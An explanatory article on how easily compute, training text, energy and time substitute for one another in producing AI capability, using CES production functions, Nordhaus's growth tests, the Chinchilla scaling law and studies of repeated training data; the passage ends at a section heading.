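# Substitution between compute, data, energy and time in producing AI capability

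## What it means for one input to replace another

Developers produce an AI model from several inputs. They run a training procedure on specialised chips over a large body of text or other data, and the arithmetic the chips perform is the model's training compute. The chips use electricity, the run takes weeks or months, and researchers must first work out what to run. These inputs grow at different rates. Over a few years, a developer might buy ten times as many chips but be unable to find ten times as much good text. Can the extra chips make up for the missing text? If so, how many are needed, and does the exchange keep working as the imbalance grows? The same questions apply to electricity, calendar time and researchers' work.

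Some things cannot replace each other at all. A thousand left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review, uses this example, along with bicycle frames and wheels. At the other extreme, a tonne of coal from one mine replaces a tonne of the same grade from another. Most inputs to AI lie somewhere in between, and researchers disagree about where. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the others. The possible bottlenecks it considers are human labour, data, and the computation used for trial runs (experimental compute), for running trained models (inference compute) and for training.

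### The elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Here Y is output, and K and L are two inputs. In most of economics, K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour, but the letters can stand for any pair of inputs. In the worked examples below, K is the scarce input and L is the one that grows.

An isoquant is a curve joining all the combinations of two inputs, K and L, that give the same output, much as a contour line joins points of equal height. Moving along it means giving up some K and adding enough L to keep output the same. In the Minneapolis Fed's teaching note *The CES Production Functions*, isoquants are straight lines for perfect substitutes and right angles for inputs that work only in fixed proportions. Other isoquants are curves between these two extremes, and some bend more sharply than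 others.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently a year later. Suppose a buyer uses inputs K and L to produce a given output at the lowest cost. If L becomes one per cent cheaper relative to K, σ is the percentage by which the ratio L/K rises. If L becomes ten times cheaper relative to K, a buyer facing σ = 0.5 raises the ratio only about threefold and so spends a smaller share of the budget on L than before. With σ = 2, the ratio rises a hundredfold and L takes a much larger share of the budget. Economists call inputs with σ below one complements and inputs with σ above one substitutes (strictly, "gross" complements and substitutes).

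Many inputs to AI have no market price. For these, relative marginal usefulness can replace the price ratio. It is the extra output from one more unit of L divided by the extra output from one more unit of K. A cost-minimising buyer makes this ratio equal to the price ratio, so the two definitions agree.

Nothing obliges σ to be the same at every point. The CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution) assumes that it is:

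Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much K matters when both inputs equal 1. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. Differentiating the formula gives the marginal usefulness of L relative to K as ((1 − a)/a) × (K/L)^(1 − ρ). When L/K rises by one per cent, this ratio falls by (1 − ρ) per cent. A one per cent fall in the ratio therefore corresponds to a 1/(1 − ρ) per cent rise in L/K, so the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

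As ρ goes to negative infinity, σ goes to zero and the formula becomes the Leontief function, Y = min(K, L), in which the scarcer input alone determines output. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a L^(1 − a), with σ = 1. At ρ = 1 output is a weighted sum of the inputs, Y = aK + (1 − a)L, so they are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite.

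Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow used the CES function in a 1961 paper on capital and labour. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits them with popularising it and notes earlier uses by Solow and by Trevor Swan in 1956, and possibly by Dickinson in 1954. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives how the 1961 paper came about.

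### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The L term drops out of the bracket and leaves [aK^ρ]^(1/ρ). Output therefore approaches

Y → a^(1/ρ) K

and never passes it. This is the ceiling: the highest output that a fixed amount of one input allows, however much of the other one adds. If σ is one or more, no such limit exists.

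The table below shows output when L rises from 1 to 1,000, first with K fixed at 1 and then with K rising to 1,000 as well. In every case, a = 0.5 and output starts at 1. The row for σ = 0.83 uses ρ = −0.2.

| Case | σ | ρ | Output with K = 1, L = 1,000 | Ceiling with K = 1 | Output with K = L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strong complements | 0.5 | −1 | about 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
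| Weak complements | 0.83 | −0.2 | about 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 0 | about 32 | none | 1,000 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | about 266 | none | 1,000 |
| Perfect substitutes | ∞ | 1 | about 500 | none | 1,000 |

Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling on output, as the Cobb–Douglas row shows. A thousandfold increase in L raises output only 32-fold, but every doubling of L multiplies output by about 1.41, so enough L can produce any level of output. At σ = 0.5 there is a ceiling. The first doubling of L adds 33 per cent to output, the second 20 per cent and the third 11 per cent, and all later doublings combined add less than 13 per cent.

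A ceiling can still be too high to matter in practice. At σ = 0.5, output reaches 90% of the ceiling when L is 9. At σ = 0.83, output reaches half the ceiling only when L is about 14,000, and 90% when L is about 230 million. For a developer who expects to multiply an input by a hundred, the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 is modest, even though only the first has a ceiling. The ceiling's height also depends on the weight a. Lowering the scarce input's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10 at σ = 0.5, and from 32 to 100,000 at σ = 0.83.

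When σ is above one, the scarce input is no longer essential. At σ = 2, a producer with 1,000 units of L and no K still has an output of 250, and adding the single unit of K in the table raises output by only 16, to 266.

The ceiling is proportional to the effective amount of K. Trammell and Korinek attach an efficiency factor to each input, and in their version, where labour is scarce, output tends to the quantity of labour multiplied by its efficiency. Doubling the efficiency of the scarce input therefore raises the ceiling as much as doubling its quantity. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds that the energy needed for a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, an early computer, and a desktop machine. A producer with a fixed supply of electricity would have had a rising ceiling throughout that period.

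The last column of the table is the same in every row because the ratio of L to K stays fixed there, so neither input replaces the other. How output changes when all inputs grow together is a separate property, called returns to scale. The CES function as written here has constant returns, so a thousand times the inputs gives a thousand times the output. Trammell and Korinek assume the same for a whole economy, because doubling every input would presumably double output. This assumption may not hold in AI research. But whatever the returns to scale, if chips, data and research staff all grew at the same rate over a decade, the improvement in AI over that decade would provide no information about σ.

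### Why σ is hard to pin down

Even when inputs do grow at different rates, moderate differences reveal little about σ. In the example above, raising L by ten per cent while holding K fixed raises output by 4.8 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 5.0 per cent for perfect substitutes. After a thousandfold increase in L, output in the two cases differs by a factor of 250. Richard Nelson made this point about the American economy in 1965, and Nerlove repeats the arithmetic. From 1947 to 1960 the capital stock grew about three percentage points a year faster than the labour force, yet assuming σ = 0.5 instead of 1 changes the predicted growth of output by only a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replied that σ may matter a great deal over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other. Computation in AI is such a case, so σ matters there, but it has to be estimated from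 data that may be a poor guide to it.

Nerlove's survey of the early estimates of σ found that slight changes in the period or definitions produced drastically different values. For the tobacco industry, the 1961 paper by Arrow and colleagues, which compared countries, put σ at 0.75. Victor Fuchs reran the regression on the same data with one added variable to separate richer from poorer countries and got 1.22, which changed the inputs from complements to substitutes. Two studies that compared parts of the United States gave 3.46 and 1.96. Similarly, for AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts σ between research compute and labour at 2.58 in one specification and about zero in another.

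AI capability has no natural unit. A researcher can express it as a test score, as the length of the tasks that a model completes or as the logarithm of either. The choice does not affect σ, which depends only on the shape of the isoquants. Any relabelling that keeps the isoquants in order leaves their shape unchanged, just as labelling a map's contour lines in feet instead of metres leaves the lines where they were. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier version of their review for readers outside economics, accordingly define σ for functions with constant returns and for any increasing transformation of them.

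The height of a ceiling, however, depends on the scale used to measure output. A ceiling at 32 times today's output becomes 1,024 times if the scale is squared, or five steps above today if one counts doublings. Diminishing returns also depend on the scale. If the output of the Cobb–Douglas function in the table is squared, it rises in direct proportion to L. On any scale, though, if K is fixed and σ is below one, some levels of capability are out of reach however much L is added. A test that stops at 100 per cent can create the appearance of a ceiling even where capability has none, because scores flatten near the top whatever σ is.

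Each estimate of σ also applies only to a particular range of inputs. The CES function holds σ constant for convenience, but Trammell and Korinek warn that the true value may be high when one input is plentiful and low when the other is, and may change over time for unrelated reasons. Using a σ measured where L is twice K to predict output where L is a thousand times K assumes that the formula holds far outside the observed range.

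How easily one input can replace another also depends on how much time is allowed. A factory that has installed its machines can do little to cut its electricity use when electricity becomes expensive, but within ten years the owner can replace them with machines that use less. Economists call this a putty-clay technology, because the owner can choose how much energy a machine will need before it is built but not afterwards. Struckmeyer (1987), in *The Putty-Clay Perspective on the Capital-Energy Complementarity Debate*, found on this basis that capital and energy are complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run, although further tests rejected both the putty-clay model and its standard rival as full descriptions of the data. The pattern would explain why energy use responds weakly to year-to-year price changes within a country but strongly to long-standing price differences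 between countries. *Models of energy use* discusses this puzzle and also considers a model with adjustment costs that reproduces both facts, but in which capital and energy remain strong complements even in the long run. A low σ estimated from annual data is therefore compatible with either view of the long run. In AI, the distinction between short and long run matters for any input that developers build into equipment or plans, and a shortage that seems impossible to work around this year may be possible to work around over five years.

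### Nordhaus's test for explosive growth

Nordhaus used σ to test whether computing could set off explosive economic growth. He notes that the cost of a standard computation fell by about half every year from 1940 to 2014, but that this alone implies nothing about the wider economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. If information and these other inputs are complements, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If they are substitutes in production, growth can accelerate without bound. Easy substitution among consumer goods could also raise growth, but only up to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

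In the model, K and L swap the roles they have in the table. K is "information capital", which improves rapidly, and L is labour, which stands for everything else and grows slowly or not at all. With σ below one, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero and output per person stops growing. With σ equal to one, growth settles at a constant rate. With σ above one, capital's share approaches 100 per cent and output becomes roughly proportional to capital. Because the economy makes capital from its own output, and that capital keeps improving, the growth rate rises. Nordhaus checked this result with a simulation that set σ at 1.25, kept labour constant and improved capital by 10 per cent a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became extremely high after about 70 years. Wages also rose very rapidly, even as labour's share of income shrank.

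The idea can be tested by tracking each input's share of income, which national accounts record. An input is behaving like a substitute if its share of spending grows as it becomes abundant. In the table's example, if each input earns its marginal product, L starts with half of all income. After L increases a thousandfold, its share is about 0.1 per cent at σ = 0.5, still 50 per cent at σ = 1, and 97 per cent at σ = 2.

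Nordhaus ran six tests on American data, most of them ending around 2015. Direct estimates of σ between capital and labour were too close to one to tell whether it was above or below, so Nordhaus scored that test as ambiguous. Three tests were negative. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was not accelerating, the ratio of capital to output was not rising, and industries outside information technology showed none of the unexplained gains expected if statisticians were missing large improvements in computing. Two were weakly positive, since capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising, though slowly. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year once capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. At the pace of the years after 2000, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Nordhaus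 concluded that the singularity was not near, and published the final version of the paper in 2021.

The tests are sound as a reading of the economy up to 2015, but the projection to 2100 is weaker. It extends a straight line even though the process is nonlinear in the model itself, and Nordhaus acknowledged that housing and measurement problems may account for much of the rise in capital's share. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators of this kind. The lab cautions that signs consistent with a takeoff do not prove that one is coming, which is one reason to watch several at once.

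An estimate of σ between capital and labour describes the machines that existed when the data were collected, a limitation that newer data on the same six indicators would not fully remove. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek hold that σ between capital and labour is at present no greater than one, and their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. On that view, AI may change σ itself. They add that even if capital becomes such a close substitute, another input in fixed supply would eventually hold output back if it complements the rest. Natural resources are the usual candidate, but they earn less than 5 per cent of income and their share is not appreciably rising, so Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit from them in the foreseeable future.

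## Model size and training text in a scaling law

A developer who runs short of text can still train a larger model on the text available. This is the best-measured case of substitution in AI because researchers can train hundreds of small models, vary model size and the amount of text separately, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14 per cent would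 have a loss of about 1.97.

### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The reducible loss is the sum of two penalties, A/N^α for a finite model and B/D^β for finite text. The team chose the five constants that brought the predicted logarithm of the loss closest to the observed one, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

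Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations in the pass that corrects the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, and their totals were within 10 per cent of this estimate.

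They mainly wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Using two other methods that did not rely on the formula, they estimated that both should grow at nearly the same rate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer for every tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

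The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of points in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. It also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla itself had 20 and the other two methods agreed with 20. DeepMind's optimiser had stopped too early because it averaged errors over the runs instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 did further damage, inflating the text penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit is

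loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent, and it restores the optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

For a model of Chinchilla's size and text, this formula gives a loss of 1.97, the sum of the floor of 1.82, a size penalty of 0.081 and a text penalty of 0.075. A model with unlimited parameters trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.89. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, and most of the excess over the floor is the text penalty. To match Chinchilla's loss on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. With fewer than about 190 billion tokens, no model of any size could match that loss.

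### The elasticity in the formula

Suppose that the two exponents are equal. The reducible loss is then AN^(−α) + BD^(−α), and raising it to the power −1/α turns it into a measure of output that grows as the loss falls:

Y = [AN^(−α) + BD^(−α)]^(−1/α)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with ρ = −α, so σ = 1/(1 + α). An exponent of 0.34 gives σ = 0.75. Converting loss to Y only relabels the isoquants, so σ doesn't change. Because σ is below 1, model size and text are complements, and increasing either one alone raises Y only up to a limit.

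Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, made this derivation explicit and extended it to unequal exponents. When the exponents differ, σ varies along the isoquant, between 1/(1 + α) where text is very scarce and 1/(1 + β) where the model is very small. They averaged DeepMind's unrounded exponents to get a single σ of 0.76. Averaging gives the exact value at the compute-optimal point, the combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss for its compute. The corrected exponents give 0.74 there, and an error of 0.02 in the exponents would change σ by about 0.01.

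After finding σ = 0.76, Hao and Merrill replaced the law with a Leontief function, in which σ is zero, to simplify their model of a profit-maximising AI company. They regard this as a reasonable approximation, but one of their conclusions depends on it. Under the Leontief function, when text is capped, the best model size does not depend on the price of compute, so cheaper chips reduce spending on training. With σ at 0.76, a larger model would still learn more from the same text, and cheaper chips would lead the company to train one.

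*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) also builds a production function from a scaling law, this one fitted to computer-vision models. Its inputs are also complements, although the function is not CES.

### Training on less text

If both exponents are 0.34, a model trained on half the compute-optimal amount of text must be about 2.5 times as large to reach the same loss. At the compute-optimal point, the size and text penalties are equal, so each can be set to 1. Halving the text raises its penalty to 2^0.34, or 1.27, so the size penalty must fall to 0.73 to keep the loss unchanged. This requires a model 0.73^(−1/0.34), or about 2.5, times as large. Training it on half as many tokens takes about 1.24 times the original compute.

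The table repeats the calculation for other cuts. The last column assumes 20 tokens per parameter at the start.

| Text, as a share of the starting amount | Parameters needed | Training compute needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 1.12 times | 1.004 times | 16 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.24 times | 4 |
| 1/3 | 5.9 times | 2.0 times | 1.1 |
| 1/4 | 15 times | 3.8 times | 0.33 |
| 1/5 | 46 times | 9.2 times | 0.09 |
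| 1/6 | 215 times | 36 times | 0.02 |
| 1/7.7 or less | no size is enough | – | – |

A developer with a tenth less text needs only 0.4 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, and one with half the text needs a quarter more. The compute needed then rises steeply. At 1/7.7 of the text, the text penalty alone equals the entire original reducible loss. Matching the original loss would then require a size penalty of zero, which no finite model can achieve.

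Under this scaling law, increasing parameters without limit while keeping the text fixed would halve the reducible loss. Multiplying both parameters and text by 7.7 would achieve the same reduction and take about 59 times the compute. Hao and Merrill use an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, two and a half years of growth, with text keeping pace, would bring as large an improvement as unlimited parameters would with today's text.

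Because the exponents are equal, the table still holds if model size and amount of text are swapped. A model half the size needs 2.5 times the text and 1.24 times the compute to reach the same loss. Developers often choose this exchange because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who trains far beyond that ratio may still be following the law, but also counting the cost of inference.

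The lower rows of the table rest on little evidence. Gopher and GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI, had between one and two tokens per parameter, so developers have built models near the row for a third of the text. The row for a quarter of the text has 0.33 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because their losses were far above the formula's predictions. Nobody has established why those losses were so high. If the shortage of text was the cause, the table understates what is needed to make up for such a cut.

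### Why compute is not a third input

In the Chinchilla law, model size (N) and the amount of training text (D) determine compute, so compute is not a separate input. A developer can use more compute only by enlarging the model or lengthening the text. If the text is fixed, adding compute means adding parameters, so a limit on compute is also a limit on model size.

One can still rewrite the law in terms of compute, C, and text by replacing N with C/(6D):

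loss = E + A(6D/C)^α + B/D^β

Text now appears in both penalties. With C fixed, more text lowers the second penalty but raises the first, because the model must be smaller. At the compute-optimal point the two effects cancel, so an extra token doesn't reduce the total penalty unless compute also increases. This is why replacing the first tenth of the text took so little extra compute.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats compute and text as the two inputs of a CES function, based on a loss formula with a separate penalty for each. In such a formula, more text always helps even when compute is fixed, which contradicts the finding that Gopher's compute had an optimal split between model size and text. The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds, because a fixed amount of text does limit what compute can achieve. But the elasticity of substitution between compute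 and text, σ, is not constant in the Chinchilla law. If both exponents equal α, σ rises from zero at the compute-optimal point towards 1/(1 + α) as text becomes scarce.

### What later fits have changed

The advice to increase model size and training text together has held up fairly well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to DeepMind's runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and obtained an exponent of 0.353 for both size and text. For Gopher's compute, the fitted law gives an optimum of 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is robust to various perturbations of the original analysis. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in many tokens at once instead of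 writing from left to right. It also found that size and text should grow at equal rates, but with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the Chinchilla law prescribes and a correspondingly smaller model.

Other work has found faults in the methods. One of DeepMind's three methods fits a parabola to the losses of differently sized models trained with the same compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that approximating the losses with a parabola can systematically bias the exponents. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the full formula describes the original runs well, but its predictions for larger runs become less accurate as their compute increases beyond the range used for fitting.

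For σ, the most important challenge concerns the formula itself. In the Chinchilla law, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount whether the text is short or long. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the slopes of the loss directly from training runs and found that extra parameters help more when text is plentiful. They proposed

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

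where k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla law. They compared the two on Farseer, a published set of 404 runs, and on SK-Grid, a set of their own. The Chinchilla law's errors were largest where model and text were most out of proportion. For the largest held-out runs on SK-Grid, the average error fell from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent with the new formula. On Farseer, the improvement for comparable runs was slight, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, though errors fell by more than half when only size or only text went beyond the fitted range.

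Changing the outer exponent k does not move the isoquants for a given α and β, so σ still depends only on α and β. But fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 changes the best-fitting values of α and β, because with k fixed the same exponents must fit both the returns to scale and σ. When k is fitted, the product kα sets the rate at which the loss falls with model size, while σ depends on α rather than kα.

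The table compares the fits, each at its own compute-optimal point. The last three columns are calculated from the fitted exponents using the method in the worked example.

| Fit | α | β | σ | Parameters needed for half the text | Compute needed for half the text | Largest cut that any model could offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.76 | 2.4 times | 1.21 times | 8.5-fold |
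| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.74 | 2.5 times | 1.26 times | 7.1-fold |
| Farseer runs, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.3 times | 1.16 times | 14-fold |
| Farseer runs, k free | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 7.7-fold |
| SK-Grid runs, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.23 times | 8.1-fold |
| SK-Grid runs, k free | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.7-fold |

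On SK-Grid, fitting the same runs gives σ = 0.75 or σ = 0.60, depending on the formula. The difference is more than ten times the uncertainty suggested by the corrected fit's standard errors. The lower value deserves more weight for those runs because its formula predicts them much better, but it does not necessarily apply to other runs. On DeepMind's original runs, Videau and colleagues found k of about 0.77 and little difference in accuracy between the formulas. They attribute part of the variation between datasets to how each team set its learning rates and batch sizes.

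Hao and Merrill list fits from 2026 for three families of models, with lower exponents of between 0.18 and 0.25. These put σ between 0.80 and 0.85 and imply that a large enough model could offset a roughly 18- to 36-fold cut in text. σ is below one in all of these fits, but the largest cut that a bigger model could offset varies widely, because it is sensitive to small changes in a low exponent. DeepMind's team hoped that better training methods would raise the exponents. If k stays at 1, higher exponents would make every extra parameter and token more productive but make it harder to substitute one for the other. With both exponents at 0.5, σ would be 0.67 and the largest cut that could be offset would be only fourfold.

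Even when the dataset and formula are fixed, the fitted constants are uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the alternative constants gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this spread occurs because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. The comparison holds the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so it measures uncertainty about returns to scale and not about σ directly. But both come from the same exponents, so a σ quoted to two decimal places deserves little confidence far outside the fitted range.

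### Fresh text, constant quality and useful capability

The law applies to text that the model has not seen before. DeepMind's scaling runs all used less than one full pass through the data, so they provide no evidence about the value of repeated text or of text written by another model. Chinchilla's training run departed slightly from this condition because it passed through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

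D also counts every token equally. A developer who doubles the text may have to accept worse text, and one who filters it may end up with fewer but more useful tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if their quality was high. *Statistical Properties of Training &amp; Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponents are not universal and can depend on how researchers prepare the data. Better text acts as a multiplier on the scarce input, which raises the ceiling. The constants also depend on the training method, and a better method can shift them, possibly by more at large scale than at small.

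A low loss is useful only for the capability it brings. If capability depends only on loss, σ is the same for both, but if two models with the same loss and different sizes have different skills, the isoquants for capability differ from those for loss, and σ could be higher or lower. Chinchilla had a lower predicted loss than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent to Gopher's 37. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but they show that loss does not fully predict performance on particular tasks.

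The ceiling is even harder to translate into capability. By the corrected formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.026, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Model size and training text do not explain the whole gain, because the team also changed the optimiser and stored the parameters more precisely. Training a model with unlimited parameters on Chinchilla's text would lower the loss by a further 0.081, more than three times the difference between the two models. The scaling law does not show whether such a model would be slightly or much more useful than Chinchilla. It also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now add much capability in later stages of training.

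## Using extra computation when data runs short

The Chinchilla law assumes fresh text, and the supply of fresh text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times what Chinchilla trained on. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text more than once, so the number of distinct tokens is smaller. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

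The companies with the leading models generally do not publish how much text they train on, so outsiders cannot tell how close these companies are to the limit. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would produce a model with 15 trillion parameters and take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reported that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so counting new pages overstates how much they add to the stock.

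Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while the compute used to train on text grows fourfold each year. If model size and text grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text. A developer with just enough text today would therefore need almost twice the available text next year and about seven times the available text in three years. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a bigger model could make up for a shortage of at most about sevenfold.

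Developers can also use computation to get more out of the text they have. Most methods multiply the value of the text by some factor, which raises the ceiling without changing σ. Because the shortage nearly doubles every year, a factor of four delays the ceiling by about two years. Other methods only reduce the computation needed to approach the ceiling. Removing the ceiling would require raising σ between computation and human data to at least one.

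### Repeating the same text

The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. They fitted a formula for the declining value of repeats:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, which the team estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeats lose value. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla law, and a similar discount applies to parameters beyond the number suited to the text. The table shows what the formula implies.

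| Passes over the text | Equivalent in fresh text | Average value of a token processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the unique text | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 times | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 times | – |

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model of the same size that used the same compute to make one pass over 178 billion tokens. A developer can therefore make up to about four passes, and do without as much as three quarters of the text, with almost no increase in loss. Within that range, repetition simply delays the point at which the shortage of text starts to limit the model. Further passes still raise the best performance the developer can reach with the available text, but each one adds less. The formula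 does not change the elasticity of substitution (σ) between model size and effective text.

The formula cannot represent a loss that rises with repetition, and in practice the loss does rise. A model that sees the same text too often memorises it and becomes worse at predicting new text, a problem called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs but expected that suitable training methods could prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, counted every repeated token as fresh and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

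loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P R N/U

Here D includes repeats, and P measures how badly a given training method overfits. The penalty grows with every repeat and is larger for big models and small datasets. With this one extra constant, the law fit both the team's own runs and the 2023 runs better than the 2023 formula did.

The 2023 team favoured using extra compute for more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues favoured larger models and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for fresh text, which the 2023 team had fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained 71 per cent of the variation in the 2023 team's single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99 per cent and removed the disagreement. In a direct test with 500 million unique tokens, the 2023 law's optimum was 950 million parameters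 and seven passes, and the new law's was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. At equal compute, the larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without using a fitted law. For each model size, they trained a series of models on fresh text only, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run with repeats. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes when the run had 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. Of the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter repeated it so many times that they ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

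When the amount of text is fixed, larger models do best with fewer passes over it. On a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. Repeating each portion of text many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, a very large difference. Computer code could also be repeated fewer times than prose before performance suffered.

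For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. That takes about 40 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass. Within the range they tested, using more compute makes the model worse, so a developer would do best to leave any extra unused. Beyond that point, compute cannot replace text, and σ is zero. However, these runs used neither of the two standard safeguards against overfitting.

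### Preventing overfitting and averaging several models

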